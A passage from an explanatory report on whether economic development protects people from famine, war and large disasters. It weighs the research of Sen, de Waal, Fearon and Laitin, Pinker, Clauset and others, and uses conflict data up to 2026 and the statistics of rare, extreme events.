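Other ranges are nearly as wide. *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025) gives credible estimates of 600,000 to 2 million deaths for Biafra, the region that tried to leave Nigeria in the late 1960s, and the foundation took 1.3 million as the middle. For North Korea in the 1990s, a South Korean charity estimated 3.5 million deaths by extrapolating from interviews with refugees, who came from the worst-hit areas. A later reconstruction from censuses gave 240,000 to 420,000.

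Better methods usually produce lower estimates of famine deaths, so the nineteenth-century figures, which often rely on colonial officials' rough counts, may be too high. But many early famines, especially in Africa, left no record. These errors are not large enough to explain the fall in famine deaths after the 1960s.

### What growth does to a failed harvest

In a poor farming region without roads, a failed harvest becomes a famine in steps, and development can interrupt each one. Food runs short and its price rises. Poor families sell their animals and then their land. Hungry people move in search of food or work and catch diseases along the way.

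Higher yields make food shortages smaller. World population has grown more than sevenfold since 1800, yet farmers now produce more food per person. Roads and railways let traders and relief workers bring in grain from elsewhere. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) compares two droughts of similar severity in northern China. The drought of 1920–21 killed half a million people, far fewer than the 9 to 13 million killed in the 1870s, partly because the country had built railways in the meantime. But the railways did not prevent famine in 1928–30, when drought struck northern China during a civil conflict and the foundation's list records 10 million deaths.

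A higher cash income protects people when food prices rise. If prices double, a family that normally spends 70 per cent of its income on food can buy only about 71 per cent of its usual food, even if it spends all its income. A family that spends 15 per cent can still buy its usual food by cutting back on other things. *Famines* (Herre, Samborska and colleagues, 2017) found that many countries had average incomes below $2,000 a head when famine struck. In the slightly richer ones, the main trigger was always war or government policy rather than the weather.

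Most famine deaths are caused by infections such as measles and cholera, which spread easily among hungry people in crowded camps. Clean water and vaccines therefore prevent many famine deaths even when food remains short. But many people can still starve where sanitation is good. During the siege of Leningrad in 1941–44, the city had good sanitation but too little food, and about 800,000 people died, few of them from contagious disease.

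In the countries that are now rich, peacetime famines had largely ended by the middle of the nineteenth century. England's last possible famine was in 1741–42. A chronicle of Japanese famines since the sixth century lists 281, none of them in the twentieth century. Droughts and cold summers continued, so this is strong evidence that societies became less vulnerable to them.

### Sen: food, and the means to get it

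The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve without any great shortage of food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he used the term "entitlement" for what a person could obtain by legal means, such as growing food, earning a wage or selling a cow. A farm labourer can starve if wages halve or the price of rice doubles, even if the shops are full. A food shortage is only one of the ways people can lose their entitlement to enough food.

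Sen's main example was Bengal, then a province of British India, where between 2.1 and 3 million people died in the famine of 1943. He estimated that Bengal had only about 5 per cent less food that year than its average over the previous five, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had pushed up prices, and traders and families hoarded rice because they expected prices to rise further. Sen blamed this "speculative withdrawal and panic purchase of rice stocks" for turning a moderate harvest shortfall into a far larger shortage in the markets. The government kept many workers in Calcutta supplied with cheap rice, while labourers in the countryside starved.

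Critics have replied that the harvest figures were little better than guesses, and that a cyclone and crop disease did much more damage than Sen thought. They may be right, in which case Bengal is weaker evidence that famines can happen without food shortages, but Sen's approach still explains who died. A bad harvest also does not excuse the government, which requisitioned rice for the war and failed to bring in enough relief.

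The 1974 famine in Bangladesh, the eastern part of the same region, is a clearer test because neither food production nor food per person had dropped significantly. It killed between 500,000 and 1.5 million people. The economist Martin Ravallion argued that severe floods led people to expect a shortage, and that panic buying then created one. Price differences between districts widened sharply, a sign that rice was not reaching the places where people needed it most.

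If people go hungry because they lack money, a government can help by providing it. During the drought of 1972–73 in the Indian state of Maharashtra, a public works programme employed up to 5 million people, who could then buy food that traders brought in. Estimates of excess deaths range from almost none to 130,000. India was still very poor, so this protection came more from organisation than from income, as did the protection from Bangladesh's cyclone shelters.

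### China, and what a strong state can do

The Chinese famine of 1958–62 caused about a quarter of famine deaths since 1870. The foundation estimates that it killed 36 million people, and other estimates range from 15 to 45 million. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how many deaths went unregistered in normal years.

The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The government forced farmers into communes and took grain from them based on harvest reports that local officials had inflated, so villages had to hand over food they needed to live on. In Sen's terms, farmers lost their entitlement to the grain they had grown. Unlike in Bengal, food production collapsed, so there was also a food shortage. Sen's theory fits both cases, but partly because almost any famine involves somebody losing the means to get food.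 It is more useful for explaining who starves and why than for predicting when a famine will come.

China's history shows that a strong state can relieve famine or cause it. The foundation lists a government too weak to help among the causes of the famines of 1876–79 and 1928–30. By 1958 the government was strong enough to organise relief across the country, but it used that strength to collect grain. A weaker state could not have taken so much from so many villages at once. The Soviet Union had done something similar in 1931–33, when requisitions and forced collectivisation killed about 6 million people. Stephen Devereux, a famine researcher, has observed that the world became able to feed everyone in the twentieth century, just as governments became more able to starve people.

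This is the clearest case so far of development raising a death toll instead of lowering it. Better administration, transport and communications helped make the requisitions possible, and the policy was meant to produce growth.

Sen thought democracy prevented famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he wrote that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". Elections give leaders a reason to act, and a free press tells leaders and the public that people are starving. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials had strong reasons to hide the famine, and the policies behind it continued for years.

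The claim holds up well for the largest famines. Herre and colleagues found only one great famine in a democracy between 1870 and 2023, which killed about 340,000 people in north-east Nigeria in 2016–19. The army was fighting the armed group Boko Haram there, and both sides were accused of restricting aid. The claim fits smaller famines less well, as the foundation records 40,000 deaths in Niger in 2005 and 3,000 in Malawi in 2002, both under elected governments. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argue that a democratic government can even gain votes by letting a small minority starve and spending the money on other people.

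Democracies are also richer than other countries on average, so some of their protection may come from income. India is the best evidence that democracy itself helps, because it was poor and democratic for decades after independence in 1947 and had no great famine. The Bihar famine of 1966–67 may weaken this evidence, because official figures show few extra deaths but demographers consider them unreliable. The Bengal famine of 1943 is also consistent with democracy protecting against famine, because Bengalis had no vote in choosing the British government that ruled them.

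Democracy does much less about ordinary hunger, which kills people every year without making news. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in the 1980s that, because its normal death rate was higher than China's, India lost more people to deprivation every eight years than China had lost in its famine.

### De Waal: starvation as a political act

De Waal goes further than Sen and treats modern famine mainly as something that governments and armed groups do to people, either on purpose or because they put winning a war ahead of keeping civilians alive. They burn crops, steal livestock, besiege towns and turn back aid convoys. De Waal and colleagues classify famines partly by how intentional they were, and reserve the most serious category for those in which governments deliberately use hunger to destroy a population.

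The foundation's list supports him for recent decades. It includes 14 great famines that began after 1990 and gives war or counterinsurgency as a cause of 13. The exception is North Korea, where floods and drought struck an economy that the government had already ruined. Drought is listed as a cause of only one of the other 13, the 2011–12 famine in Somalia. In the 1870s, it was a cause of every great famine on the list.

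Two features of the list make the contrast look sharper than it is. De Waal and colleagues count deaths from disease and deprivation during long wars as famine deaths, even where food was not the main problem, so their list will contain many wars. They also take the causes from historians' accounts, and admit that their judgement of intent is subjective. But definitions don't explain why drought has faded from the list. Farmers still lose harvests, but in countries at peace they seldom die in large numbers as a result.

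De Waal and colleagues overreach when they write that their data easily refute the idea that better farming, cheaper food or more aid is the route to preventing famine. Their data include only famines that happened, just as disaster databases leave out storms that killed nobody. If roads, wages and relief stopped a hundred droughts from becoming famines, war would have caused most of the famines left in the data, and the measures that prevented the others would look irrelevant.

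Wealth also helps people survive a wartime blockade, though not reliably. The Netherlands lost about 23,000 people in the "Hunger Winter" of 1944–45, far fewer than the 300,000 who died in poorer Greece, also under German occupation. Germany, then one of the world's most advanced economies, lost 763,000 people to the blockade of 1917–19. Harvest failure alone now rarely kills on a large scale, but war or policy can still cause famine even in fairly rich places. How often such famines occur will depend largely on whether wars become rarer.

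### Sudan, Gaza and the 2020s

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that United Nations agencies and aid organisations run together, decides when a food crisis counts as a famine. It has five phases, and an area is in famine, the fifth, if it passes three thresholds:

- at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food
- more than 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished
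- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger and related disease

At that rate, a population would lose about 7 per cent of its people in a year. These thresholds measure how severe hunger is in one place, not the total number of deaths. Yemen may have lost more people to hunger in early 2017 than South Sudan, although only South Sudan had a declared famine.

In August 2024 the IPC's review committee confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's Darfur region, and later in other parts of Darfur and Kordofan. In August 2025 it confirmed famine in Gaza City and the surrounding area. Both famines came from war and restrictions on aid, and the famine in Gaza eased when the restrictions did. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026) reports that child malnutrition fell significantly once more food arrived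 after the ceasefire of October 2025. The famine was over by July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026). COGAT, the Israeli agency that controls the crossings, rejected the IPC's July analysis and called its methods flawed (Halabi 2026, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*).

Sudan has had no comparable reprieve. Nearly 19.5 million people, two in every five, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse in May 2026, according to the World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). Drought has since worsened the hunger. allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026) reports that October surveys of two camps in South Darfur found acute malnutrition in 38 per cent of children at one and 30.8 per cent at the other. Both figures pass the famine threshold for malnutrition, but the IPC also needs evidence on food and deaths to classify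 a famine.

Nobody has a reliable death toll for Sudan. The foundation's entry for 2023–24 is "100,000+", a placeholder it uses when it is sure a famine killed at least 100,000 people but has no authoritative estimate. By the foundation's count, famine deaths in Gaza did not reach 100,000. Gaza's health ministry had attributed more than 400 deaths to malnutrition by the ceasefire, but such counts miss people who died of infections they would have survived if well fed.

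The rise in the foundation's figures for the 2020s depends heavily on the Central African Republic, which accounts for 553,000 of the 1.2 million deaths. That would be about a tenth of the country's population, although no single place there met the IPC's criteria for famine. Without that entry, the rate for 2020–2024 would be about 1.5 per 100,000, the same as in the 2010s, but a proper count for Sudan would raise it. Famine deaths have probably stopped falling. Even with the Central African Republic included, the rate is only about 3 per cent of what it was in the 1940s.

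### Aid as protection

Wealthy countries can protect people in other countries by sending relief, which can work quickly. The United Nations declared famine in parts of South Sudan in February 2017, and aid had ended it by May. Over the same months, the share of the country's population in a food crisis or worse rose from 32.3 to 45.2 per cent. The aid had gone to the people closest to death and had not solved the wider crisis.

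This protection depends on donors as well as access, and donors have been cutting back. The IPC's October alert on Sudan, *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan* (2026), attributes the shortfall in aid to major funding gaps as well as insecurity. Hürriyet Daily News' *1.4 mln people in Gaza may face severe food insecurity by year's-end* reports that the number of people in Gaza facing high levels of acute hunger was likely to rise from 1.2 million in the spring of 2026 to 1.4 million by December, and that agencies were reducing aid for lack of money.

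The cuts have also affected famine warning systems. In early 2025 the United States shut down FEWS NET, its famine forecasting network, and later reopened it. Bouscaren (2026), in *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down*, reports that the network then stopped publishing data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, and planned to resume in September 2026. The effect of the cuts on famine deaths is hard to measure because they reduced both the supply of food and the information about who lacked it.

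The current El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to many regions, will test how much protection against famine remains. In the 1890s, droughts linked to El Niño killed millions of people in India. In November 2026, two United Nations agencies listed 16 places where hunger was likely to worsen, up from 13 in June. They considered Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen to be in the gravest danger (Schoenthaler, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, 2026). All five have armed conflicts. The drought has also added southern Africa and the dry farming belt of Central America to the list (FAO, *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots*, 2026). If relief arrives and the pattern of the past half-century holds, those two regions will lose crops and income but relatively few lives.

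## Does development make wars rarer or less deadly?

War is the main cause of recent great famines, and it also kills many people directly. Civil wars mostly happen in poor countries, but the two deadliest wars between states involved the most industrialised countries of their time.

Civil wars killed more people than wars between states in the second half of the twentieth century. In an early version of *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2002) counted 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, with about 3.3 million battle deaths, and more than 120 civil wars, with at least 16.2 million deaths. The typical war between states lasted less than three months, while the typical civil war lasted about six years.

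New civil wars began at a fairly steady 2.2 a year over that period, while average world income nearly tripled. Only about 1.8 ended each year, so the number under way grew to 24 by 1999. These figures are weaker evidence against the idea that growth brings peace than they seem, because the number of countries also grew. Dozens of colonies became independent, most of them poor, and civil war is especially likely in a country's first two years of independence.

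### Civil war and income

Fearon and Laitin (2003) estimated the chance that a civil war would start in a given country in a given year, controlling for factors such as population, terrain and recent political upheaval. Income was one of the strongest predictors. Each $1,000 less in income per head (in 1985 dollars) was associated with 41 per cent higher odds of a war starting that year. The last column of the table below converts their ten-year risks into a yearly hazard rate.

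| Income per head | Position among countries | Chance of a new civil war in ten years | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $573 | Poorer than 90% | 18% | 2.0% |
| $1,995 | Median | 11% | 1.2% |
| $9,505 | Richer than 90% | 1% | 0.1% |

Among the former colonies of Africa, Asia and the Middle East, $1,000 less income per person was still associated with 34 per cent higher odds of war, so the pattern does not simply reflect the peacefulness of Western countries.

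There are two main explanations for why poorer countries have more civil wars (Holtermann 2012, *Explaining the Development–Civil War Relationship*). One is that poor young men have less to lose by joining a rebellion. *Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler 2004) compared measures of grievance, such as inequality and a lack of political rights, with economic measures of how easy it is to build a rebel army. The grievance measures explained little about where wars began between 1960 and 1999, and the economic measures explained considerably more.

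Fearon and Laitin prefer the other explanation, that poor countries have weak states. Most rebel forces are small, often a few hundred or a few thousand fighters, and a government that knew who and where they were could easily defeat them, so rebels survive by hiding. Hiding is easier where there are few roads, and where the police know little about what happens in the villages. Soldiers who cannot tell rebels from farmers often punish both, which gives the farmers a reason to help the rebels.

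Oil exporters offer a rough test of the weak-state explanation, because oil can make a country richer without making its government any better at running the countryside. Fearon and Laitin estimated that an otherwise typical country had a 10 per cent chance of a new civil war in a decade, and a 21 per cent chance if it depended on oil exports. The higher risk fits the explanation, although oil also makes control of the government more valuable. Mountains also roughly doubled the risk. Democracy, which seems to help so much against famine, made no clear difference once income was held constant, and neither did ethnic diversity.

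All of these estimates come mainly from comparing different countries, and war itself makes countries poorer. Fearon and Laitin used income from the year before each war to reduce this problem. But if investors expect a war, they will withdraw their money early, and income will fall before the war starts.

### Rainfall as an experiment

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall to isolate changes in income that war could not have caused. Wars do not change the weather, but rain affected incomes because only about 1 per cent of cropland in the typical African country was irrigated. For 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, they estimated how much of each year's economic growth rainfall could predict, then tested whether that part of growth predicted conflict.

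In a sample of African countries, a fall of five percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of conflict, defined as at least 25 battle deaths in a year, by more than 12 percentage points the following year. Since these countries were in conflict 27 per cent of the time, that is an increase of nearly half. Surprisingly, the effect was no weaker in the richer countries.

The method can show that bad economic years help to trigger or prolong fighting, but not that forty years of steady growth will make a country peaceful, because rainfall causes only short-lived changes in income. It also assumes that rain affects war only through the economy. That may not be quite true if, for example, heavy rain washes out the roads that armies use, though Miguel and colleagues tried to rule out such effects.

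Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found a different problem. Miguel and colleagues had measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next. If a region that normally gets 1,000 millimetres gets 1,300 one year and 1,000 the next, that measure shows a 23 per cent drop even though there was no drought. When Ciccone used the amount of rain in each year instead, conflict was more likely two years after a wet year, and not significantly more likely after a dry one. In newer data, which ran to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict.

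In *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel and Satyanath (2011) replied that people may react to a loss compared with last year, even if this year is normal by longer standards. They also showed that the estimated effect of growth on conflict was still negative when they used amounts of rain instead of changes, though it fell just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. They found that rainfall no longer predicted economic growth in Africa after 1999, perhaps because more of the growth came from outside farming. If so, the lack of a link between rain and war in recent data is little evidence about whether income affects war. It may even be a small sign that development helps, since a failed rainy season no longer drags down the whole economy.

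Rainfall data can't really settle whether income shocks cause civil wars. Rain predicted growth only weakly even before 1999, and updated versions of the conflict and rainfall databases don't fully match the old ones for the same years. Export prices are more promising, because a country that exports coffee or copper can lose income for years when the world price falls. *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak* (Ciccone 2020) found that falling export prices sparked civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa and in a much wider set of countries. An earlier study by Bazzi and Blattman, which used the same data but weighted each country's exports differently, had concluded that they did not. Ciccone's finding carries some weight because he was the leading critic of the rainfall study, yet he still found an effect of income shocks when he used prices.

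### Countries that never have civil wars

*Poverty and Civil War* (Djankov and Reynal-Querol, 2010) challenged the long-run link between poverty and civil war. The link disappeared when Djankov and Reynal-Querol added country fixed effects, the method that also made the effect of income on flood deaths disappear. It also disappeared when they compared countries with one another while holding constant some facts about their distant past, such as their population in 1500 and how many European settlers died of disease. They concluded that history made some countries both poor and violent, and that poverty itself was not the cause. They got the same result with data going back to 1825.

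There are two reasons to think this goes too far. First, comparing a country only with itself can't show the effect of income if the country had no civil war in the period, as is true of Sweden and nearly every other rich country. The comparison therefore misses the most striking fact in the data, that rich countries almost never have civil wars. Second, economists use settler deaths to explain why some colonies ended up with better institutions and therefore became richer, so holding settler deaths constant may remove part of the effect of income.

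The link between income and civil war may also differ by region. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* confirms that the effect of income does not hold in a worldwide sample after controlling for country and year effects, but finds that it does hold in sub-Saharan Africa. This would make sense if extra income matters most where civil war is a real possibility.

So falling incomes probably help to start civil wars in poor countries, and rich countries almost never have them. As with floods, it is hard to tell whether a poor country becomes safer from civil war by growing or by acquiring the kind of state that also makes growth possible.

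### Wealth, trade and peace between states

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who must pay for a war and fight in it will hesitate to start one, and that the spirit of trade cannot coexist with war. Modern versions of the argument add that conquest has become less profitable, because an invader can seize a coal field or a wheat plain, but much of a software company's value is lost if its staff leave.

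In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal studied pairs of countries over more than a century and found that two democracies, or two countries that traded heavily with each other, were less likely to get into armed disputes. Erik Gartzke, in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), attributed peace to economic development and open capital markets instead, and found that democracy explained little more once he accounted for them.

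These findings met the same dispute as those on civil war. In *Dirty Pool* (2001), Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon found that the peaceful effect of democracy disappeared when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. Defenders of the original result pointed out that this comparison discards most of the evidence, because most pairs of countries have never fought.

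The two world wars are the obvious objection to the idea that development makes wars rarer or less deadly. According to estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, the United States, Germany, Britain, Russia and France produced about three-quarters of the world's manufactured goods in 1913. All five fought in the First World War, even though Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English writer Norman Angell had argued that conquest was no longer profitable because modern economies depended so much on one another. He may have been right about that, but war still broke out four years later.

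Industry made it possible to fight these wars on that scale, though it did not cause them by itself. Railways could supply millions of soldiers at the front for years, factories could replace the shells they fired, and governments could count, tax and conscript nearly everyone. The administrative strength that prevents rebellions also lets a state fight much bigger wars against its neighbours. Charles Boehmer and David Sobek's *Violent Adolescence* (2005) found that countries at middling levels of development were the most prone to armed disputes. They argue that the poorest countries lack the means to fight abroad and the richest lack the desire. This would be a Kuznets curve for war, with the risk rising and then falling as countries develop, though a country at low risk can still have a neighbour at high risk.

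Wealth helped some countries survive wars. In the Second World War the United States lost about 0.3 per cent of its population, and the Soviet Union roughly 14 per cent. But oceans on both sides also protected the United States, and Germany, which was far richer than the Soviet Union, still lost millions of its people.

### The long peace

The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "long peace". Steven Pinker made it central to his argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the centuries. By his figures, war killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people in the world per year at the worst of the Second World War. The rate fell to about 30 during the Korean War, to single figures in the 1970s and 1980s, and to less than one in the early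 twenty-first century.

Pinker attributes the decline to strong states, trade, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers and better reasoning. Most of these tend to come with development. Others credit nuclear weapons, which may have made great powers more cautious while making the worst possible war far deadlier.

Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) notes that anthropologists were among those who disputed Pinker's claims. One objection is to measuring war deaths per head. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found in 2017 that larger societies lose a smaller share of their people to war, whether or not they have a state. A village of 100 can send 25 fighters, but no country of 100 million has ever sent 25 million. The death rate would therefore fall as societies grew, even if people were just as ready to fight.

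A long stretch without a giant war may not mean that the danger has fallen. In the first half of the twentieth century, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that the sizes of wars, like those of epidemics, follow a heavy-tailed distribution. He also found that wars seemed to start almost at random. If both are true, we should expect such stretches now and then even if the danger stays the same.

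Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb pressed this point in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They collected more than 500 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and scaled each death toll to the size of today's population. Historians' estimates for old wars vary widely, so they repeatedly changed the numbers at random within the range of the estimates to check that their results did not depend on any one figure. Because no war can kill more people than exist, they also transformed the data so that the standard mathematics for extreme events would work, then converted the answers back.

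One study found that the average toll of a large war is probably much higher than the average of the wars on record, because the record is too short to include enough of the very worst. It also found no trend in the gaps between large wars. The gaps between wars that killed at least 10 million people, scaled to today's population, averaged more than a century, so seven decades without one was weak evidence of a decline. But historians know less about the wars of the year 500 than about those of 1900, and missing wars would make the past look more peaceful than it was, which could hide a real decline.

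Aaron Clauset used a shorter but better record in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). It covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Wars in this record began about once every two years. Clauset fitted a curve to their sizes. On that curve, the chance that a large war reaches a given size falls by about 30 per cent if that size is doubled, and by about 70 per cent if it is multiplied by ten. He then simulated thousands of histories with no trend, in which wars kept starting at the same rate and their sizes were drawn from the same curve.

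Real history did not stand out among the simulated ones. Wars in the largest quarter began about once every six years before 1940 and about once every 13 years afterwards, but many of the simulated histories had quiet stretches as long as the one after 1945 and violent ones as bad as 1914–45. Clauset estimated that the quiet since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the simulated histories could no longer easily match it.

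The largest wars are so rare that even a halving of their rate would take generations to prove. If they had kept beginning roughly once every six years, there should have been about ten between 1940 and 2003, but there were five. The chance of seeing five or fewer at that rate is around 6 per cent. This is suggestive, but starting the count in 1940 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because people noticed the long peace only after it had happened.

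Clauset found that the record of wars is consistent with an unchanged danger of war, but it is also consistent with the danger having halved in 1945, so his result does not show that the danger stayed the same. He accepted that it did not refute the proposed reasons for the long peace, though he thought it showed that the peace might be more fragile than its admirers believe. His model uses only the dates and sizes of wars, so it does not account for changes in relations between countries. For example, France and Germany fought three big wars in 70 years and now share a currency and an open border.

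Pinker made a similar reply to Taleb. He said he had discussed Richardson's work at length and had never claimed that a huge war was impossible. His claim was that violence had declined and that there were reasons for it. This is a fair defence of the historical claim, but readers who took comfort from the book were mostly interested in the future, where the statisticians' objection applies.

Some statisticians side with Pinker. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), used much the same list of 95 wars but modelled all their sizes, including the small ones. They found that the year that best divided the list into two different patterns was about 1950, and that the wars after it tended to be smaller. Using every war gives their method more power to detect a change. However, the evidence then comes largely from ordinary wars,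 while the long peace matters mainly because of the giant ones.

### Fewer deaths per head, same chance of escalation

Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that people on both sides of the debate over whether war is declining had mixed up several different things, including how often countries use force, given how many pairs of countries are in a position to fight, and how far a war escalates once it has begun. Deaths per head of world population depend on both, but that rate also falls when the population of countries at peace grows, even if no war kills fewer people.

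An invented example shows how far apart these measures can drift. It counts only giant wars, each killing 5 million people.

| | Earlier century | Later century |
|---|---|---|
| Wars that begin | 40 | 20 |
| Chance that a war becomes giant | 5% | 8% |
| Expected giant wars | 2 | 1.6 |
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 8 million |
| Average world population | 2 billion | 8 billion |
| Deaths per 100,000 people over the century | 500 | 100 |

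Deaths per head fall by 80 per cent, even though each war has become more likely to escalate. There is also about a 19 per cent chance that none of the 20 later wars escalates, in which case the death rate from giant wars would be zero and the danger would not show up in the data.

Braumoeller measured separately how readily countries fought over the past two centuries and how far their wars escalated. For the first, he divided the number of times countries used force by the number of opportunities they had, counting mainly neighbours and great powers. This rate rose for most of the period, even as countries developed, and fell substantially only with the end of the Cold War. For escalation, he compared battle deaths with the populations of the countries at war, and found no sign that the distribution of war sizes had changed between periods. He estimates that a war that passes 1,000 battle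 deaths has about a 1 per cent chance of killing more people in battle, relative to the populations involved, than any war between states in the last two centuries.

A one per cent chance per war, with one new war every two years, gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one such war in a century. The one per cent estimate relies on the same kind of extrapolation as Clauset's. His model, pushed much further, gives a typical wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, some 60 times as many as in the Second World War. That figure deserves little trust because it is so far beyond the data. Such a war would need weapons that did not exist for most of the years he studied, and it might not follow the old pattern.

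A fall in battle deaths overstates any fall in war, because armies now save many soldiers who would once have died. Tanisha Fazal's *Dead Wrong?* (2014) attributes this to body armour, quick evacuation and better surgery. American forces traditionally had about three wounded for each soldier killed, but in Iraq and Afghanistan they had closer to ten. These gains support the vulnerability claim, but they also mean that a battle with 1,000 deaths today may involve far more fighting than one with 1,000 deaths in 1900.

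### The latest figures

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden keeps the most widely used count of current conflicts. It recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, more than in any other year since its records begin in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. They include the conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, which analyses the same data, also lists the fighting between Thailand and Cambodia.

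The record number of conflicts somewhat overstates the danger. A conflict needs only 25 battle deaths in a year to count, and there are more than twice as many countries as in 1946, so there are many more borders to fight over. But 13 of the conflicts were full wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year, and that is the most wars since 1992.

| Kind of violence | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|
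| Conflicts involving at least one state | about 153,000 |
| Killing of civilians by governments or armed groups | about 76,500 |
| Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels | about 14,500 |
| All organised violence | about 244,600 |

Total deaths were about 187,000 in 2024. Killings of civilians account for the whole increase in 2025. They rose from 14,200 to 76,500, mostly because of Sudan, where a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher in October. Deaths in conflicts involving states fell slightly but remain very high by recent standards. According to a summary of Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, more people died in these conflicts in the past five years than in the 20 years before 2021.

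First counts of war deaths are often too low. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg 2023) counted 237,000 deaths in 2022. A year later, *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues 2024) raised the count for 2022 to 310,000. These counts also leave out people who died of hunger or disease because of a war, and in Sudan there could be very many such deaths.

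The 153,000 deaths come to about 1.9 per 100,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people. That is at least twice the rate Pinker reported for the early 2000s, and well under 1 per cent of the rate at the worst of the Second World War. The long decline in deaths per head has partly reversed, but so far the reversal is small compared with the decline.

The deadliest current war is between two countries that are not poor. Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths worldwide. In 2024 the World Bank moved Russia up to high income and Ukraine up to upper-middle income. The war contributed to both changes, because military spending had raised Russia's output, and Ukraine's income was divided among fewer people after millions had fled.

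## Does protection against ordinary disasters extend to the largest ones?

Most floods, epidemics and wars are small, but a few giant ones account for a large share of the deaths. Nearly all the evidence that wealth protects people comes from small and medium-sized disasters, because those happen often enough to compare. A country can become much safer from these while remaining almost as exposed to a giant one.

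### Why an average says little about the worst events

Suppose a poor country faces small disasters, large disasters and one giant disaster. It then grows rich and builds dams, hospitals and a weather service. These prevent 90 per cent of the small disasters and 75 per cent of the large ones but do nothing against the giant one.

| Size | Deaths in each | Expected number in 1,000 years, before | Deaths, before | Expected number in 1,000 years, after | Deaths, after |
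|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Large | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Giant | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| All | | 1,021 | 530,000 | 106 | 506,000 |

The number of disasters falls by 90 per cent, but the expected toll falls by less than 5 per cent. People living there would usually see a much larger improvement, because the chance of a giant disaster in any one century is only about 10 per cent, and in a century without one, deaths fall from about 3,000 to 600.

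How much the largest disasters add to the expected death toll depends on how fast disasters become rarer as they get bigger. If doubling the size of a disaster halves its probability, disasters that kill between 1 and 2 million people add as much to the expected toll as those that kill between 1,000 and 2,000. If doubling the size cuts the probability by less than half, the largest disasters add the most. In Marani and colleagues' data on epidemics, doubling the size cuts the probability by 39 per cent, and for wars the figure is about 30 per cent, so in both cases the largest events add the most to the expected toll.

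Doubling the death toll probably cuts an event's probability by more for European weather. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, analysed 4,055 floods, storms and extreme temperature events in the European Union between 1980 and 2023. The costliest 5 per cent caused 64 per cent of the economic losses, and the cheapest 75 per cent caused 7 per cent. Deaths were similarly concentrated. Their central estimate implies that, among the deadliest events, doubling the toll cuts the probability by about three-quarters, though the margin of error runs from just over half to nearly all.

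Four decades of records leave the likely toll of the largest disasters very uncertain. Pacifici and colleagues estimate that a disaster among the worst one in a thousand would kill between 8,600 and 120,000 people. The deadliest event in their data, the Italian heatwave of 2003, killed 20,089. They found no sign that the shape of the tail of the death-toll distribution had changed over time, using about 800 events at a time. But only about 15 events in each batch were extreme enough to count, so they could have detected only a large change.

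### The worst one per cent

In *Natural Disaster Risk and the Distributional Dynamics of Damages* (2018), Coronese, Lamperti and colleagues studied the worst disasters directly by applying quantile regression to 10,901 weather disasters recorded in EM-DAT from 1960 to 2015. Instead of tracking the average over time, as an ordinary regression does, this method tracks a chosen rank, such as the death toll that only one disaster in a hundred exceeds.

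In their simplest model starting in 1980, the toll that one disaster in a hundred exceeds fell from nearly 1,600 deaths to about 450 by 2014, and the toll that one in ten exceeds fell from about 155 to about 45. Both fell by roughly 70 per cent, so protection seems to have improved about as much against one-in-a-hundred disasters as against one-in-ten disasters.

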